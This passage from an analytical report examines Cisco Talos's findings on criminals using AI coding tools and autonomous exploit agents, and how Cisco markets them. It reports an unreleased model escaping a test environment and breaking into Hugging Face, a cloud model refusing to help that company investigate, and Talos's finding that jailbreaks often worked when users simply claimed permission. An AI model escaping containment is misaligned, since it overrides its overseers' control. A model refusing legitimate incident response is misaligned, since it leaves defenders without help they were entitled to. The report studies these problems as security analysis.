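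Google's evidence of autonomy is stronger than Talos's evidence on UAT-10147, because exploit_agent can go from an update to an attempted attack by itself. Google's evidence on results is weaker, because it did not disclose how many break-ins succeeded. Data stolen from victims was on the server, so some did, but nobody can calculate a success rate like the one for the CyberPanel servers.

The two companies largely agree on the attackers' methods. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said attackers were mostly exploiting "known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale. UAT-10147's confirmed break-ins fit that description. The most immediate consequence for defenders is less time to install updates, since an attacker with such a system can begin work as soon as a fix is published. Otto noted that defenders have one advantage, because the tools sacrifice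 stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces.

A third group of investigators, The DFIR Report (2026), found a similar exposed server in April 2026. It held more than 13,000 files, and its operator used Claude Code and the agent program OpenClaw in daily work on stealing credentials. Talos is therefore not alone in seeing criminals use ordinary AI coding tools. But the prompt logs and all three servers belonged to operators who had failed to protect their files.

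## How Cisco uses the findings in its AI security business

Talos mostly studies criminals who use AI against other people. Cisco's main AI security product, AI Defense, instead protects the AI applications that a company builds or uses. Cisco's marketing often presents the two together.

### What Cisco offers

Cisco launched AI Defense in January 2025 and announced an expansion of the product in 2026 (Cisco, 2026). Its technology came largely from Robust Intelligence, a startup known for automated attacks that test AI models for weaknesses. Cisco probably completed its purchase of the startup on September 24, 2024, the date given in an update to the original announcement, *Fortifying the future of security for AI* (2024), although Cisco's product page dates the purchase to October 2024.

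AI Defense is meant for attacks such as someone trying to talk a bank's website chatbot into revealing other customers' details. If the same person uses an uncensored model at home to write a phishing email to the bank's staff, AI Defense has no access to that conversation, so an email filter or a secure login system has to stop the attack.

In February 2026, Cisco announced its "biggest-ever updates" to the product, including protections for AI agents while they use tools. In March, Cisco (2026) introduced a self-service edition for developers and DefenseClaw, an open-source framework for running agents securely.

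The purchase also brought in the team behind Foundation AI, the group that makes Cisco's own security models. Cisco's *Foundation-sec* describes the group's first release, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. Cisco's model pages list a chat version released on August 1, 2025 (*Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct*, 2025) and a version trained to reason through problems released on January 28, 2026 (*Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning*, 2026). Security teams can run these models on their own computers. Each needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, which one high-end graphics card can provide.

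Giving away a model can still help Cisco's sales. At its 2026 customer conference, Cisco (2026) called its AI POD hardware "the perfect platform" for hosting the security model. Techzine's *Cisco Foundation AI takes on key role within Identity Intelligence* reported that Cisco had also built a version of the model into one of its products.

### From research to sales message

A month after the June 2025 survey, Cisco's Middle East office promoted it in a press release carried by Zawya. Fady Younes, the regional head of cybersecurity, said the research showed a need for AI governance, user vigilance and basic security controls. He named AI Defense as one way Cisco could help.

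The survey is only loosely related to AI Defense. The product is relevant to the attacks on AI systems that the survey covered, such as hidden malicious functions in downloadable models, but it does little about the survey's main subject, criminals who use models to attack others. Cisco did acknowledge in the release that many criminal AI tools are scams.

Cisco's first *State of AI Security* report had come out a few months earlier. Cisco (2025) said Talos research supported its passage on attackers' use of AI. VentureBeat covered the report on April 4, 2025, according to Best of AI's *Cisco* (2025), and TAO Daily reprinted the article. The article credited Talos with finding that GhostGPT, DarkGPT and FraudGPT sold for as little as $75 a month, and described them as ready-to-use products with dashboards and regular updates.

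Talos's failed attempt to buy FraudGPT undermines that description. The $75 was an asking price, and at least one of the three products did not exist. The article appeared before Talos reported the failed purchase, so neither Cisco nor VentureBeat ignored a published result. VentureBeat also mixed Cisco's findings with its own reporting, so some of the description may not have come from Cisco. But SC Media's *Weaponized LLMs escalating cybersecurity risks* repeated the price without the correction and added that such products often come with customer support.

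The same coverage cited a separate study by Cisco's AI researchers on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on specialized material. *Fine-tuning LLMs breaks their safety and security alignment* compared Meta's Llama-2-7B with versions that Microsoft had fine-tuned for fields such as medicine, finance and law. It reported that the fine-tuned versions were more than three times as susceptible to jailbreaks and 22 times as likely to produce harmful output.

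This is a useful warning for a hospital or law firm that customizes a model, because customization can weaken the model's protections even when the new training material is harmless. The researchers did not test FraudGPT or any other criminal model, although VentureBeat introduced the result right after a passage about "weaponized" models for sale. The ratio is also hard to interpret without the starting rate. If the original model gave a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests, the fine-tuned one would do so 22 times. Cisco later reused the research in a sales booklet for AI Defense, where it fits better because the product's customers are the companies with this problem.

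The 2026 edition came closer to what Talos later found in the prompt logs. Amy Chang, one of its main contributors, told IT Brew in *AI risks are getting more sophisticated* (2026) that attackers were using existing productivity tools for malicious ends. Most of the report covered the security of companies' own AI, including agents and the models and data those companies download. Cisco lists the report among the featured resources on its AI Defense website.

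Some of Cisco's promotion went further than the evidence. *Unpacking the State of AI Security in 2026* (Cisco, 2026), the announcement for an April 2026 webinar, said that attackers were using AI to automate "the majority of the cyberattack chain". That may be true of some attacks, but most of the operators Talos studied still chose the targets and handled failures themselves. Cisco also said in the announcement that 83% of organizations plan to deploy AI agents and only 29% feel ready to secure them. In its introduction to the report, Cisco (2026) had presented those figures as the situation at the start of 2025.

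A customer keynote in Denver, *Invisible Enemies*, was worse. Storm (2026), an engineer in Cisco's security technology office, called WormGPT, FraudGPT and two similar products the "4 horsemen of the apocalypse", nine months after Talos had concluded that FraudGPT was a scam. He also claimed on a slide that 14% of major corporate breaches in 2025 were fully autonomous, a figure he took from a website's collection of statistics. Even in November 2026, Google's researchers said the threat was at a stage that still involved at least one human operator.

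The keynote ended with Duo, Cisco's secure login product, and the slogan that all successful attacks had used stolen credentials. UAT-10147 got into many of its victims' servers through software flaws, so "all" is wrong. Protecting credentials is still good advice, and Storm could have supported it with Talos's own cases.

### Shields up

*Shields up* (2026), Cisco's June guidance on AI-enabled attacks, is more careful. Cisco had early access to two restricted models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and said testing them had changed its view of future attackers. It expected similar abilities to become widespread, giving less skilled attackers more software flaws to exploit. Unlike Talos's reports, which describe what criminals have done, this is mainly a forecast based on the models' abilities.

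The guidance puts basic measures first: secure logins, prompt updates, limited access rights and a full inventory of equipment. Cisco acknowledged that improving these would often reduce risk sooner than new technology alone. It also advised customers to replace anything that no longer gets security updates with modern systems. This advice is sound, since customers can't patch such devices, but Cisco makes networking equipment and profits when customers replace it.

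Cisco also wants to stop issuing a CVE (a public, numbered record of a software flaw) for every minor flaw and to include the small fixes in regular updates. It argues that AI will find too many flaws to list separately and that detailed records help attackers write exploits. Both arguments are reasonable, and UAT-10147 did rely on known flaws. But the change would also shorten the public list of flaws in Cisco's products and give customers less information for deciding which updates are urgent.

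### The safety penalty

In August 2026, David Bianco of Talos argued in *The safety penalty* that model refusals hurt defenders more than attackers, because attackers can choose a model that does not refuse. The title refers to the time a security team loses when a model refuses to explain an exploit or take apart malware.

Bianco's main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, but the model refused. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, delayed the company's response. Bianco pointed out that Hugging Face works with such models for a living and that most organizations could not have switched so easily.

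The argument is strongest for emergencies. A defender may need to notice only one step of an attack, which Bianco considers one of the defenders' main advantages, but they lose part of it if an investigation stalls after the first warning. A provider can also change a model's behavior without notice, so a task that worked last month may fail during a break-in. According to Bianco, open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning that once made the refusals worth tolerating.

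Bianco wants organizations to control the limits on their own AI, which he calls "operational sovereignty". He described four ways to get it, each with a drawback:

- An organization can run a model on its own hardware, which is expensive and takes expertise.
- It can rent capacity from a host that adds no refusals of its own, but dedicated capacity is often scarce.
- It can keep using a leading cloud model and send refused requests to a smaller model of its own, which means maintaining two systems.
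- Companies in one industry can share a model, but they would have to agree on rules and might all need it at once.

In a later Cisco Talos newsletter, he said security teams should set guardrails according to their own needs and be able to lift particular ones temporarily.

Bianco's claim that the adversary "pays none of this penalty" is overstated. The criminals in Talos's logs mostly used commercial models, which sometimes refused their requests, and VOLTA's author planned for refusals. Attackers therefore face a penalty too, though apparently a small one, since Talos found that guardrails did little to stop them.

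This argument is also in some tension with Talos's finding that users could often get past guardrails simply by claiming to have permission. If such claims usually work, an honest analyst should be able to get help by telling the truth. Both the argument and the finding could be right if newer models refuse more often, or if models refuse requests to analyze malware more often than requests to write ordinary-looking code. Talos could check by giving the same models defenders' requests and requests from the criminals' logs, then comparing the refusal rates.

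Talos tested 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings on security tasks and found that more reasoning sometimes led to weaker or blocked answers. The newsletter gave no figure for how often models blocked a request, so Bianco's advice that security teams measure their own refusal rates is sensible. More such measurements would show whether the Hugging Face case was typical.

The main objection to relaxing models for defenders is that criminals pose as testers. If providers had relaxed their models for anyone who claimed to be defending a network, the operators in the August study would have had an even easier time. In IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, Nick Biasini, a senior technical leader at Talos, found it "really tough" to see how to support legitimate testing while keeping criminals from doing the same thing.

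Bianco's proposal avoids part of this objection, because a company that runs its own model does not loosen the restrictions on anyone else's. But hosts that add no refusals would have to check their customers, and criminals can steal a legitimate customer's access. Axios reported that some of the attackers Talos studied appeared to be using companies' compromised AI accounts. An unrestricted model inside a company would be an attractive target for such attackers.

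Bianco left out an option that Cisco already uses. Providers can check an organization's identity and then give it a less restricted model, as Anthropic and OpenAI did for Cisco. The provider would no longer have to guess from each prompt whether the user is honest. But smaller security teams might not qualify, and the provider would keep the control that Bianco wants to take away.

### Which advice follows from the findings

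The recommendations that Talos's evidence supports best are mostly old ones.

| Advice | Support in Talos's findings | What Cisco can sell |
|---|---|---|
| Install updates and restrict administrators' login pages | Strong: UAT-10147 exploited flaws that already had fixes | Little that is essential |
| Protect passwords and login sessions | Strong: VOLTA and the credential harvester steal them | Duo |
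| Replace equipment that no longer gets updates | Indirect: attackers look for known flaws | Networking equipment |
| Use AI agents for defense | Limited: attackers are getting faster, but the cases do not show how well defensive agents work | Security software and AI hardware |
| Protect the company's own AI applications | Weak: most cases involve criminals using someone else's model | AI Defense |

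Companies do face attacks on their own chatbots and agents, so the last row does not mean AI Defense is a bad product. The evidence for these attacks comes mainly from Cisco's other research, such as the fine-tuning study.

Biasini's advice on agents is more modest than much of the marketing. He told IT Brew that defensive agents should first make analysts faster, and warned that searching huge amounts of network data with AI is expensive. For companies that already use agents, he recommended limiting their access and recording their prompts and actions. He also suggested traps, such as monitoring an unused part of the internal network, where any scan is suspicious. Burton (2026), in *The Good Chocolate*, promoted similar recommendations from him in December.

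In the September newsletter *Should you care about an "AI slowdown"?*, Bianco (2026) put basic security ahead of better AI. He said that inventories, limited access rights and divided networks do more to stop attacks, whether by people or AI agents. He thought defenders could gain more from using existing models well than from waiting for new ones.

### How far to trust Cisco

Cisco gains when customers worry about AI attacks, and Talos is part of its security business, so Cisco has a reason to present Talos' findings as alarming. Talos also has a reason to get the technical facts right. Cisco Talos' *Inside the Talos 2025 Year in Review* describes its intelligence as feeding "directly into protections for customers", and a false description of malware leads to poor detection.

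Talos often resists that temptation in its full reports. It disclosed its failed purchase, UAT-10147's low success rates and the absence of confirmed CLOSEDQUORUM victims, none of which helps sell AI security. Fetterman, who found CLOSEDQUORUM and VOLTA, also warned in the title of a Cisco blog post that fine-tuning models for security can create a "hidden evasion risk". Cisco's Foundation AI group makes such models.

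Cisco also gives away several tools, including the Foundation AI models, DefenseClaw and an open-source assistant for finding hidden attackers, which Techzine's *Cisco launches agentic security tools for autonomous AI security* covered. Free tools can attract paying customers, but outsiders can also test them more easily than they can test claims in a keynote.

The exaggeration tends to appear when people, including those at Talos, shorten the research for a wider audience. Burton's newsletter said UAT-10147's AI-assisted focus on particular flaws had "proved highly effective at establishing access", but in the report it was promoting, the group's success rate on CyberPanel servers was well under 1%.
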